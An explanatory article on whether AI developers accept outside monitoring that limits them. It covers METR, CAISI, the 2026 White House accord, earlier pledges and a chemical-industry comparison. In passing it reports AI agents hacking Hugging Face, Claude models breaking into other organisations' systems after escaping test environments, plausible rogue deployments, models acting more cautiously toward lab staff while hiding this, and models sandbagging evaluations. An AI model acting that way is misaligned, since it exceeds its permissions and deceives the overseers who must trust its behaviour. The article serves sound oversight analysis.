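# Do AI companies accept outside monitoring that limits their own development, and how can that be tested?

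## What outside monitoring is, and when it limits a developer

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and xAI (now part of SpaceX) are the best known. Microsoft, Amazon and Chinese companies such as Z.ai also train large models. Since 2023, several of these companies have let outsiders test their models, read internal documents and, more recently, work in their offices. These are forms of external monitoring, which is any arrangement in which people outside a developer observe its models, records, staff or decisions.

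Unlike monitoring, a constraint is a rule or power that can make a developer do something other than what it would have chosen. A company can be closely watched without being under any constraint, though people often assume otherwise.

Suppose a company called Northlake invites outside evaluators to test a new model, and they find that the model can switch off the logging that Northlake's engineers use to keep track of it. Northlake publishes the findings in full and releases the model on schedule. The company has accepted extensive monitoring, but the monitoring has not constrained it. If Northlake's largest customer had a contract that withheld payment until the evaluators signed off, the same finding would probably delay the release.

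A developer can also be constrained without being monitored. A law could forbid Northlake to release any model that can switch off its own logging, but give no outsider the right to check. Only Northlake's engineers would then know whether the company had broken the law.

### What there is to limit

A developer makes a model in a training run. For weeks or months, thousands of specialised chips adjust the billions of numbers (the weights) that determine how the model behaves. The run usually includes reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the training software makes behaviour that scores well more likely.

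A release makes a model available to people outside the company, either through an app or paid API that the developer can later shut off, or by publishing the weights, which can't be undone. Internal deployment is the developer's own use of a model, such as to write software or run experiments, whether or not the model is ever released.

Stopping power, the authority to delay, halt or reverse, can apply to a training run, an internal use or a release. It matters which one, because a limit on one may not affect the others. For example, a promise to hold back a release does not restrict a model that already writes code inside the company.

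### Who does the monitoring

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. It relies mainly on donations and takes no money from AI companies, though it uses a lot of free model access from them. The UK AI Security Institute is a British government body that tests frontier models. The EU AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. Unlike METR, it enforces a law, the EU's AI Act.

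The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and its official name has changed again since the Trump administration adopted "Super Intelligence" as its term for AI. CAISI does pre-deployment testing, which is testing by outsiders before a model's public release. It announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and added Google, Microsoft, and xAI in May 2026, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often gave it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed.

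That access is substantial, but the agreements are voluntary, and the tasks listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* include no power to hold a model back. One of the tasks is to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technologies by foreign governments.

### Five links between watching and limiting

For monitoring to limit anything, five things have to happen.

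1. **Access.** Outsiders see the models, records or people that bear on the question.
2. **Finding.** They reach a conclusion that someone could act on.
3. **Reporting.** They can tell people whom the developer does not control.
4. **Response.** Someone with authority has to do something about it.
5. **Cost.** Ignoring the finding costs the developer something it would rather keep.

If each of the five links held 80% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold about 33% of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). This is only an illustration, because real failures tend to cluster, but it shows why better access alone helps less than one might expect.

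METR's early work is an example of outside testing that, by METR's own account, fell short of oversight. In 2023, when its staff were still a team at the Alignment Research Center, they tested versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and ran a similar pilot on Anthropic's Claude. After some observers took this work for auditing, Beth Barnes of METR wrote in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* (May 2024) that METR had audited neither model and that the pilots were "not providing meaningful oversight".

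Her reasons concern three of the links. On access, the team could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further on particular tasks, which can bring out abilities that ordinary prompting misses), and it never had the final version OpenAI released. On reporting, a non-disclosure agreement covered everything, so METR had neither the right nor the duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. On response, nobody formally expected the results to inform a decision to deploy. Given these gaps, the question of consequences for ignoring METR hardly arose.

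Access has improved a great deal since. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning the models write before answering. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic went further in October and brought in six METR employees. They are embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. The volume of material is a poor measure of access, though. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko (2026), in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need to talk to people.

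Outside monitors with good access can still fail to reach a conclusion, and the developer's own conclusion then stands. Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about loss of control are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove, and that no settled method exists for measuring whether an AI system would try to undermine human control. Cotra is an evaluator at METR, so she is describing the weakness of her own tools. Models' behaviour adds to the difficulty. Researchers at the nonprofit lab Transluce told Krywko that frontier models behave somewhat differently depending on whom they appear to be talking to, giving more cautious answers to AI lab employees. The effects were small on average, but newer models no longer show in their visible reasoning that they have recognised the person.

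Outside evaluators sometimes reach a conclusion that differs from the company's. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but they also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Developers usually set such thresholds in a safety framework, their own document specifying which capabilities trigger which safeguards. Monitoring could start to matter in disagreements like this one, because a developer needs no outside pressure to act on a conclusion it already shares.

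A developer can weaken outside reporting without blocking it by using a redaction right, which is the power to remove material from an outside report before publication. Anthropic used this right on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. Readers could therefore see the conclusions but had to take much of the reasoning on trust.

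In the early 2026 pilot, any participant could leave silently before approving the use of its non-public information. The published report names only the four participants that stayed to the end, so readers cannot tell whether any others started. METR wrote that the pilot was "not designed to provide robust accountability".

Response requires someone who has the power to stop the developer and must take the finding into account, such as a regulator, a judge, a board, or perhaps a customer with the right contract. Without such a person, the finding is only advice, though advice can still do good. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, cite pre-deployment tests by the UK institute and CAISI that found safety problems, which the developers fixed before release. They add that a company expecting an independent review may invest in better safeguards before anyone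 finds a problem. Both effects are good reasons to want monitoring, but they are weak evidence that it constrains developers, because most companies would want to fix a flaw they can fix cheaply and on schedule. A developer's response to a finding that would delay the product by months, or force the developer to abandon it, would be stronger evidence.

The consequences a company faces for ignoring a finding depend on whether it made a voluntary commitment or is subject to a binding rule. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no court or regulator can enforce as such. One example is the safety pact that the White House unveiled in September 2026, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). A binding rule is a duty in law or contract that someone outside the company can enforce. A company could also face consequences other than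 a fine. Brundage and colleagues point out that governments could make purchasing contracts depend on an audit, and insurers could do the same with cover. A company that can ignore a finding without consequences may still act on it, but that depends on what its managers want at the time.

### Why testing the public product does not settle it

Anyone with a subscription can test a released model, and a lot of useful research starts that way. It cannot answer the question here. Brundage and colleagues give four reasons why they expect non-public information to matter more over time:

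- Developers may keep some dangerous systems for internal use, or give versions with fewer guardrails to selected customers.
- They may publish less about risks and safeguards, because criminals could use the details.
- Systems made of several interacting models will be harder to understand from their final output.
- More capable models may deceive their testers, or deliberately perform below their ability.

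Internal deployment is the largest of these blind spots. METR concluded in its pilot that agents inside the four companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents operate without human knowledge or permission, though not to make them highly robust. METR based that judgment partly on how each company used and monitored its own agents, which customers cannot see. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues that developers should disclose how they decide to scale up and how they manage the risks of internal use, and should protect whistleblowers better, so that the public has some assurance that they follow those policies.

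Testing a company's product also doesn't necessarily show whether the company accepts outside limits. CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, a model whose weights Z.ai had published in June 2026. Anyone can download and test such a model without the developer's permission, so the assessment doesn't show whether Z.ai would let an outsider stop it from doing something.

### Three positions a developer may hold

Suppose all five links could be made to hold. A developer might still refuse the arrangement, accept it on conditions, or accept it outright.

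An **unwilling** developer will not give anyone else the power to limit it, whatever its rivals do. Its motive may be profit, or a sincere belief that regulators would judge badly or that slowing down would only let a more reckless company take the lead. An unwilling developer may still allow extensive monitoring, as Northlake did.

A developer that is **willing if rivals are** makes a conditional commitment, a promise to accept a limit only if the others do too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called on the whole industry to slow the growth of AI capabilities and warned of a commercial "race to the bottom". Vonk (2026) noted in *Anthropic wants to slow AI down* that only one of the plan's three steps, the embedded evaluators, was a commitment, while the other two were requests to everyone else. Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call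 for a slowdown in new developments* that the leaders of other large AI companies joined the call within days.

Companies have a reasonable argument for making the promise conditional. Audits take money and time, and Brundage and colleagues warn that if only the careful companies pay for them, those companies fall behind while the public stays exposed to the careless ones. Cotra likewise thinks that a durable reduction in risk will probably need shared standards, enforced uniformly across the industry and national borders. But a company that makes a conditional promise gives up nothing until the condition is met, and it may also be the one that decides whether that has happened.

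A developer that is **willing alone** accepts the limit regardless of what rivals do. Accepting a limit means giving someone else the power to refuse, which a developer can avoid doing even when it chooses to slow down. After a run of incidents in 2026, including one in which OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing their RL training to improve safety, as Cotra notes. Neither waited for the rest of the industry, and the decisions may have been expensive. But each company made its own decision and presumably can reverse it. Amodei (2026) allows for both choice and constraint in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writing that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back.

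A developer might accept limits only if its rivals were limited too. Until they are, it will carry on just as an unwilling developer would. Telling the two apart requires indicators, which are observable facts that are more likely if a developer is willing to accept constraint than if it is not. Public support for a worldwide slowdown is a weak indicator, because an unwilling company could offer it while giving up little. A signed contract that lets an outsider delay a release is a strong indicator, because an unwilling company would have little reason to sign it. But that contract would cover only releases, and the same company might refuse any outside say over what it trains or how it uses its models internally.

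## Reading a voluntary commitment clause by clause

Most of the promises that AI companies make in public are looser than a contract of that kind. They are voluntary commitments, and they differ a great deal in how much a company would have to change to keep them. The differences tend to sit in small words such as "appropriate", "aim" and "independent". Six questions help a reader to find them:

1. Who must act? This means which companies, and also which of their models and which uses.
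2. What exactly must they do? A useful test is whether two fair-minded people who knew all the facts could still disagree about whether the company had done it.
3. By when?
4. Who checks, and what do they get to see?
5. What lets the company out? An exit can be open, like an expiry date or a condition about rivals, or it can hide in an adjective.
6. What follows a breach?

Suppose that Northlake, the invented company from earlier, publishes this promise: "Northlake will work with independent experts to test its most advanced models where appropriate." Northlake could keep this promise while doing almost nothing. Its own managers decide which models are the most advanced and which experts are independent. The promise sets no deadline, so a test a year after release would satisfy it. If someone complains that a model was released untested, Northlake can answer that testing wasn't appropriate,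 and no outsider can prove otherwise.

Suppose Northlake writes this instead: "Before we release a new flagship model, or let more than 100 employees use it, the UK AI Security Institute will have 30 days to test it and may publish what it finds. If it reports a critical flaw, we will wait until it confirms the repair." Anyone could use the dates and the institute's reports to check whether Northlake had kept most of this commitment.

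Even the better version leaves the last question unanswered. If Northlake put a penalty into a contract with a customer, the customer could sue, and the promise would become a binding rule. Voluntary commitments therefore do badly on this sixth question almost by definition, and a reader has to rely mostly on the other five to tell a strong commitment from a weak one.

Vague wording doesn't prove bad faith. When several companies and a government negotiate a text, they often settle on words they can all accept, and people who expect the technology to change may avoid details they would soon regret. But a company that wants to do nothing would accept the same words, so signing them is little evidence that a company intends to act.

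### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed a two-page document, one page of which held the signatures. Duball calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, while the American Presidency Project, an archive of presidential papers, lists it as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

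Companies that train and deploy frontier models should, under the accord, set up four layers of control. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes them as follows:

- **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as their developers intend) during training and deployment. This includes risks involving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The company should also ensure that its models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
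- **An internal checking team.** Its members confirm that the controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended, and that someone fixes the problems they identify.
- **An external auditor or evaluator.** An independent outsider assesses whether the controls are working.
- **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and ensure that the company fixes the problems.

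The accord applies to the six companies that signed it, which do not include Microsoft, Amazon or any Chinese developer. A missing signature is hard to interpret without the company's reasons, since a company might stay out because it finds the terms too strict or too loose, or because nobody invited it. The accord covers training as well as deployment, so unlike a promise about releases alone, it would apply to models that no customer has seen yet. It is less clear whether "deployment" includes internal deployment, because developers often use the word to mean release.

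The main verb in the companies' obligations is "monitor", and a company can monitor a danger closely and then carry on. The clause about hacking is the most concrete because it describes an outcome. Anthropic had reported four cases of Claude models getting into other organisations' systems without authorisation after reaching the internet from test environments, and Mascellino notes that Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents. If the clause is read literally, the next such incident at any of the six companies would breach the accord, and outsiders would know this as soon as the incident became public. But no developer can currently guarantee how its models will behave, so the companies presumably understood "ensure" to mean "try hard to ensure". On that reading, an incident alone would not show a breach, and the accord would have no clause that is easy to test.

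The duty to fix problems has a similar weakness. The reported terms do not define which problems need fixing or set a deadline for fixing them. A developer could respond to a finding by retraining the model, adding a filter, or perhaps deciding that its standard had been too strict. The four commitments also do not require the developer to hold a model back in the meantime.

The third question, about time, could not be answered in September because the accord gave no dates for its commitments. The companies did not supply dates until December.

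Three groups do the checking, and two of them are inside the company. The third is an outside auditor, who assesses under the accord whether the controls work, not whether the model is safe enough to release or whether the company should train the next one. Suppose Northlake's controls include software that raises an alarm whenever a model switches off its own logging. If the auditor tests the alarm and finds that it works every time, the report will be favourable even if Northlake's model switches off its logging every day.

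Avani Desai has made the most detailed public criticism of this clause. She heads Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain business if the companies had to use accredited assessors, but her argument can be checked against the accord's terms. Desai (2026) wrote in *Schellman CEO* that the signers agreed to independent assessments without settling who qualifies to carry them out, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour.

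She gives the example of a firm that accepts a narrow scope, runs its tests and issues a favourable report. If the firm helped to design the controls, its objectivity is in doubt. If the main risks lay outside the scope, customers may take a limited finding for an endorsement of the whole system. Her remedies come from financial and cybersecurity auditing:

- minimum qualifications for assessors
- disclosure of commercial relationships before the work begins
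- defined criteria and published methods
- independent review of the assessor's own quality
- reports that state what the assessor left out

She also distinguishes between technical evaluators, who understand how models behave and how attackers might use them, and assurance professionals, who know how to examine governance and evidence. Neither group is qualified to judge everything. The accord accepts an "auditor or evaluator", so a company could hire whichever kind is less likely to find its weakness.

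These remedies would make the findings more trustworthy. They would not give the auditor any stopping power. In Desai's own account of how a dispute should go, the evaluator stands by the evidence about a serious flaw, and the developer then decides whether the flaw warrants more testing, a repair or limits on release. (Who pays the auditor, and who controls the published report, raises further problems that come up later.)

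President Trump sounded doubtful about outside inspection. After the meeting he told reporters that it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models", as Duball reported. The remark is odd, since the pact includes an external auditor, and it suggests that the White House did not have an intrusive inspection in mind.

The accord gives its signers fewer ways out than one might expect. They acknowledged that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but they committed themselves whether or not that happens. The reported terms also contain no condition about rivals, even though Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese developers remain outside the accord. If the commitments required companies to give up much, this would be good evidence that they are willing to act alone. But a company that already has safety staff and a board gives up little by signing, and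 it hardly needs an exit clause when the terms are undefined and there is no penalty for breaking them.

Duball found that the White House had announced no means of enforcing the agreement, which Trump called "morally binding". Trump listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with harmful uses of AI, but that has no bearing on a company that fails to hire an auditor. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

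"Morally binding" does mean something, because six chief executives and presidents put their names to specific sentences in front of cameras, and anyone can now quote those sentences back at them. That may be uncomfortable for a company that cares about its reputation with customers, staff or investors. But it only works if people notice a breach, which depends on whether the promise is clear enough to check.

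### The dates set in December

Nine weeks later, the companies made the accord more precise after meeting with the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Semafor reported the resulting deadlines on 3 December, and the White House published them that evening on one of its X accounts. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists five deadlines, which apply to all six signers (SpaceX now appears in place of xAI). The right-hand column below shows what an outsider could check.

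| Deadline | Commitment | What an outsider could check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the company says that it has one |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name, if either party discloses it |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Whether the roadmap exists, and which dates it contains |
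| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Very little, unless the company publishes the standards |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have a committee of independent directors meet and review compliance | Whether the company says that the committee met |

The roadmap is the easiest to check, because the companies promised to announce it. If a company has announced nothing by 1 January, outsiders can see that it has missed the date. The roadmap may also be the most useful of the five, since it should contain further dates that people can check. Its usefulness depends on how specific the company makes it, because "We will strengthen our monitoring during 2027" would count as a roadmap, and so would a list of twenty controls with a month beside each.

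Several of the signers employed people to study the safety of their models long before the accord, and such a company could meet the clause on an internal team by renaming an existing group. The clause constrains a company only if it had no such team, or if the new team gets powers that the old one lacked. The published commitment doesn't specify the team's size or authority.

Hiring an auditor is a real step for a company that has never had one. But the companies promised to hire an auditor by 31 December, and, as Stan points out, nothing fixes when the auditors must finish. A company could sign an engagement letter on 30 December, agree on a scope in the spring and receive a report in 2028 without missing any date on the list. The list also leaves out several things that would decide whether the audit matters:

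- what the auditor may see, including models that the company uses only internally
- whether anyone outside the company will read the report
- how soon the company must respond to a serious finding
- whether training or release has to wait for that response

Another difficulty is that the auditor is due by the end of December, a month before the minimum standards, so an auditor who starts promptly may at first have no agreed standard to audit against. A company might naturally ask the auditor to help write the standards during that month, but the firm would later be judging its own work, which is the conflict Desai warned about. A company can avoid this by keeping the two jobs separate, but the published commitments do not require it to.

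The board meeting and the standards are both due by 31 January. If a company leaves both until the last day, its directors will review compliance with rules that are only hours old. The companies also promised only to "aim" to hold the meeting, even though the board is the one body on the list that could overrule management. That wording makes the commitment nearly impossible to break, because a company whose directors never met could truthfully say it had aimed to bring them together.

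That last point deserves some weight because directors, unlike an outside auditor, can usually refuse to approve a plan or replace the chief executive. A committee with real authority could therefore delay a release. However, the published item covers a meeting and a review and does not include a power to refuse. How much power such committees have in practice depends on each company's corporate structure, which the accord does not change.

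The White House published the dates before any of them had passed, so they are not yet evidence of how any company behaves. But they allow a simple test. On 1 January a journalist can ask each of the six companies the same four questions: who is your auditor, what is the auditor allowed to see, when will the audit end, and will you publish it? Answering all four would go beyond what a company promised, and would be better evidence of willingness than its signature. If a company refuses even to name its auditor, it may still have kept its word, but outsiders could not tell.

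### How the wording compares with other pledges

The accord belongs to a series of voluntary texts that began in July 2023, when seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made commitments to the Biden White House. They promised to carry out internal and external red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, and to draw on independent experts for "all major public releases of new models within scope". The word "public" excludes internal deployment, and each company can decide which releases are "major". The scope covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier".

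The word "current" in the scope clause can be read in two ways. The document names GPT-4 and Claude 2 among its examples of the frontier, which suggests that "current" meant July 2023. If so, the promise soon covered almost every large model. But "current" could also mean the date of each release, in which case a company whose models never surpassed the frontier would never have to test them. The companies said the promise would last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force.

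The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, were stronger in two respects. They had a deadline, because each company was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in France in February 2025. Each company also promised that if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds, it would "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Unlike the 2026 accord as reported, this promise covers development as well as release, and includes a case in which the company must give up a project.

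The weakness is that each company set its own thresholds and judged for itself whether its safeguards had brought a model below them. Companies were to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" and to explain "how, if at all" outsiders took part in assessing the risks, so a company could comply by explaining that they took no part. The signers also reserved the right to change their approach as the science developed, provided that they explained the change in public. This gives them a lot of room to back out, but the public explanation at least lets outsiders see when a company does so.

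The same qualifier appeared again two years later in the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November 2026. The signers promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines and no common limits on risk, The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The White House accord is stricter, but only on this point. Its promise of external assessment has no such qualifier in the published accounts, so a company that hires no auditor has clearly broken its promise.

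The newest pledge came in December, when developers including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft agreed to ten "Dumfries House Principles". LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the principles grew out of a meeting with King Charles III in Scotland. One aim is "a human-centred approach to the development and application" of AI. It is hard to imagine what evidence would show that a company had breached this aim, so it fails the second question and the others do not arise.

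The lists of signers are weak evidence of which limits each company can tolerate, because a company can sign most of the texts without changing its plans, and its reasons for staying out of one may have more to do with politics than with safety. OpenAI and Anthropic signed all five. Google and Meta signed the White House accord but not the Paris Call, while Microsoft did the reverse. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu (now Z.ai) all signed the strongest commitment in the series, the promise in Seoul not to develop a model at all. What they did about it afterwards belongs with the record of earlier promises.

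### The case for flexible self-regulation

Some people see the accord's looseness as an advantage. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londoño, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, described the accord as a path toward a standard of self-regulation and "in many ways a positive step", but added that it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. The administration holds a similar view. At the signing, the vice president praised its preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

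The best argument for this approach is speed. By the time legislators' rules take effect, the technology they were written for has changed. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the principles and legislative proposals in an earlier report by a House task force on AI, Duball noted. The accord, by contrast, had no dates at first and five dates nine weeks later. The December list partly supports Zuckerberg's statement in September that "this is a start".

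Trump opposes federal legislation and Congress is at an impasse, so in the short run the federal choice is probably between a voluntary accord and nothing. Compared with nothing, even a vague promise to hire an auditor is a gain. Companies that would fight a statute may agree to try an audit, and everyone could learn from the trial how to write a better rule.

Critics reply that the trial tends to become permanent. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* says that soft law, meaning norms that nobody can enforce in court, was meant to be temporary. Treating it as a lasting solution, it warns, could produce "a decade of voluntary commitments and no enforceable accountability". Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center went further, telling NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers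 would reduce the harm.

The history of the 2023 commitments partly supports the critics. Regulation was expected to replace them, but more than three years later the White House was collecting signatures on another voluntary text, in which the signers acknowledged that legislation "may eventually" make sense. Some states have since passed their own laws, but no federal statute has replaced the commitments.

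The six companies and the White House tightened the accord in nine weeks without a vote, and they could loosen it just as quickly. An outsider who had relied on the December dates, such as a hospital that chose an AI supplier because of a promised audit, would have no say in the change and probably no claim against anyone.

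## Checking earlier promises against the record

Older promises, unlike the accord, already have a record to check. The useful cases are promises that became hard to keep, because even an unwilling company will keep an easy one.

Suppose Northlake promised in 2024 to publish a safety report with every new model, and has since done so five times. Each report was ready before the launch, so keeping the promise never caused a delay. Now a rival is about to release a similar model, and Northlake can get there first only by launching before its sixth report is finished. Its choice is better evidence of whether it will keep the promise when doing so slows it down than the five earlier reports combined.

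Outsiders rarely hear about such weeks. Counting what companies have published is much easier, and the most thorough check of a whole set of promises uses that method.

### Scoring the 2023 White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on the 2023 White House commitments: the seven original signers, eight that signed in September 2023 (including Nvidia, IBM and Cohere), and Apple, which signed in July 2024. xAI never signed, so it has no score.

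The commitments fall under eight headings, including red-teaming, watermarking and public reporting. The researchers split these into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the pledge's wording. The heading on model weights, for example, became three indicators: whether the company has cybersecurity practices for its weights, whether it has a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limits access to staff who need it.

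Sixteen companies and 30 indicators make 480 pairs. For each pair, the researchers searched the company's own publications up to 31 December 2024 and used an AI search tool to find documents they had missed. Two researchers then scored the pair independently. A pair scored 1 if the company's public documents showed that it had done what the indicator describes, and 0 otherwise.

The two scorers agreed on 363 pairs, or 75.6%, and the whole team discussed the rest. Two people scoring by coin toss would have agreed about half the time, so this rate is less impressive than it sounds. The researchers blame much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the commitments.

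The average score was 52%. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each scored 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators. Google got 24, Meta and Amazon got 20 each, and Apple got 4.

The 16 companies did worst on securing model weights, earning 8 of a possible 48 points, an average of 17%. Eleven of them, including Meta and Nvidia, got none. Weight security matters because anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. Companies did best on watermarking, at 92%, but many earned those points by not making audio or image models.

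The scores measure what companies disclosed, so the 17% isn't an estimate of how well they guard their weights. A company may have good reasons not to describe its security in public, and only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that companies that made such prominent public promises should show how they keep them.

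The same limit can also make a company look better than it is. The scorers gave credit for a constructive step even if the company also did something that worked against the same goal. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platform prevents the detection of some child abuse.

OpenAI's high score is a more important example. The scorers credited it with internal red-teaming. But Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, written a year after the first pledges, cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed through its internal testing of GPT-4o in one week. "We basically failed at the process," a whistleblower told the Post. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, also told Transformer that OpenAI's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws,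 excluded problems with its models. OpenAI still received both points for bounties. It may have changed the programme in the meantime, or the scorers may have read the pledge generously. Stein-Perlman thought the wording was so vague that a bounty with large gaps "arguably complies".

Even a perfect record of conduct would not show whether the pledge changed anything. The first seven signers averaged 69%, compared with 42.5% for the September group. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business practices fitted the commitments better. If so, some companies may have promised what they were already doing. The researchers recommend that signers publish a report six months after making a pledge, partly so that outsiders can see what the companies did differently because of it.

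The evidence is almost two years old, and publishing safety frameworks has become less voluntary since then. California, New York and the EU have adopted rules that require frontier developers to publish them (Anthropic, 2026). A framework published because of such a rule is evidence that the company obeys the law, but weaker evidence that it would have accepted the duty by choice.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which uses different criteria and covers nine developers, also shows changes in rank. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all received failing grades. Mistral replied, in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), that the approach penalises companies that publish their weights and leave customers to add their own controls. That is a reasonable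 objection to the ranking, but it doesn't show whether Mistral has kept a particular promise.

### What it takes to measure conduct

The chemical industry once made a similar pledge, and in that case researchers could measure what companies did. During the 1980s the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, partly because of the accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, that killed thousands of people. In October 1989 the industry's main US trade association responded with a programme called Responsible Care, which required every member to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices.

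The codes called for companies to run programmes to reduce pollution but didn't set a level to reach. Each company chose its own targets and graded its own progress once a year. AI developers have much the same freedom when they write their own safety frameworks.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members of the programme reduced their pollution faster than other chemical companies. They could do this because American factories above a certain size must report their toxic releases to the Environmental Protection Agency. The study covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, which included several years before and after the programme's launch.

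The researchers first had to make the emissions comparable, since a pound of arsenic does more harm than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They weighted each chemical by the inverse of the quantity that a company must report if it spills. A chemical with a one-pound limit therefore counts 5,000 times as much, pound for pound, as one with a 5,000-pound limit. A facility's total for the year is

E = Σ (weight of each chemical × pounds released).

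They then estimated what a facility of that size, industry branch and year would normally emit, and subtracted this from its actual emissions to measure how dirty it was for its type. Finally, they averaged the results for each firm and compared the yearly improvement of members and non-members.

Companies that polluted more than others in their branch of the industry were more likely to join the programme. After joining, they improved no faster than non-members. In the simpler statistical models they improved more slowly, but that difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. The evidence that the programme did not speed up members' improvement is therefore stronger than the evidence that it slowed it down.

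Meanwhile the whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. A member could truthfully have reported a large improvement since signing. Only the comparison with non-members shows that the pledge probably had little to do with it.

The study has weaknesses. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully than other firms, which would make them look dirtier, and the models explain only a small part of why some companies improved more than others. The study also covers only one case. King and Lenox contrast it with nuclear power, where an association of plant operators is said to have greatly reduced the risk of accidents. That association was backed by a regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It twice sent the commission its own assessment, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. A board member of the chemical association described its approach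 as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had expelled nobody for breaking the codes.

The chemical industry later added mandatory compliance and auditing to the programme, according to the trade magazine Chemical Processing. So a weak pledge can be strengthened, but the study's results are a reason not to assume the programme worked before then.

No one could run the same study on AI developers today. It would need a public register of something like how often each company's models broke out of their test environments, recorded in the same units for every company. Until such a register exists, outsiders have to judge developers by individual decisions.

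### The Seoul deadline and late safety reports

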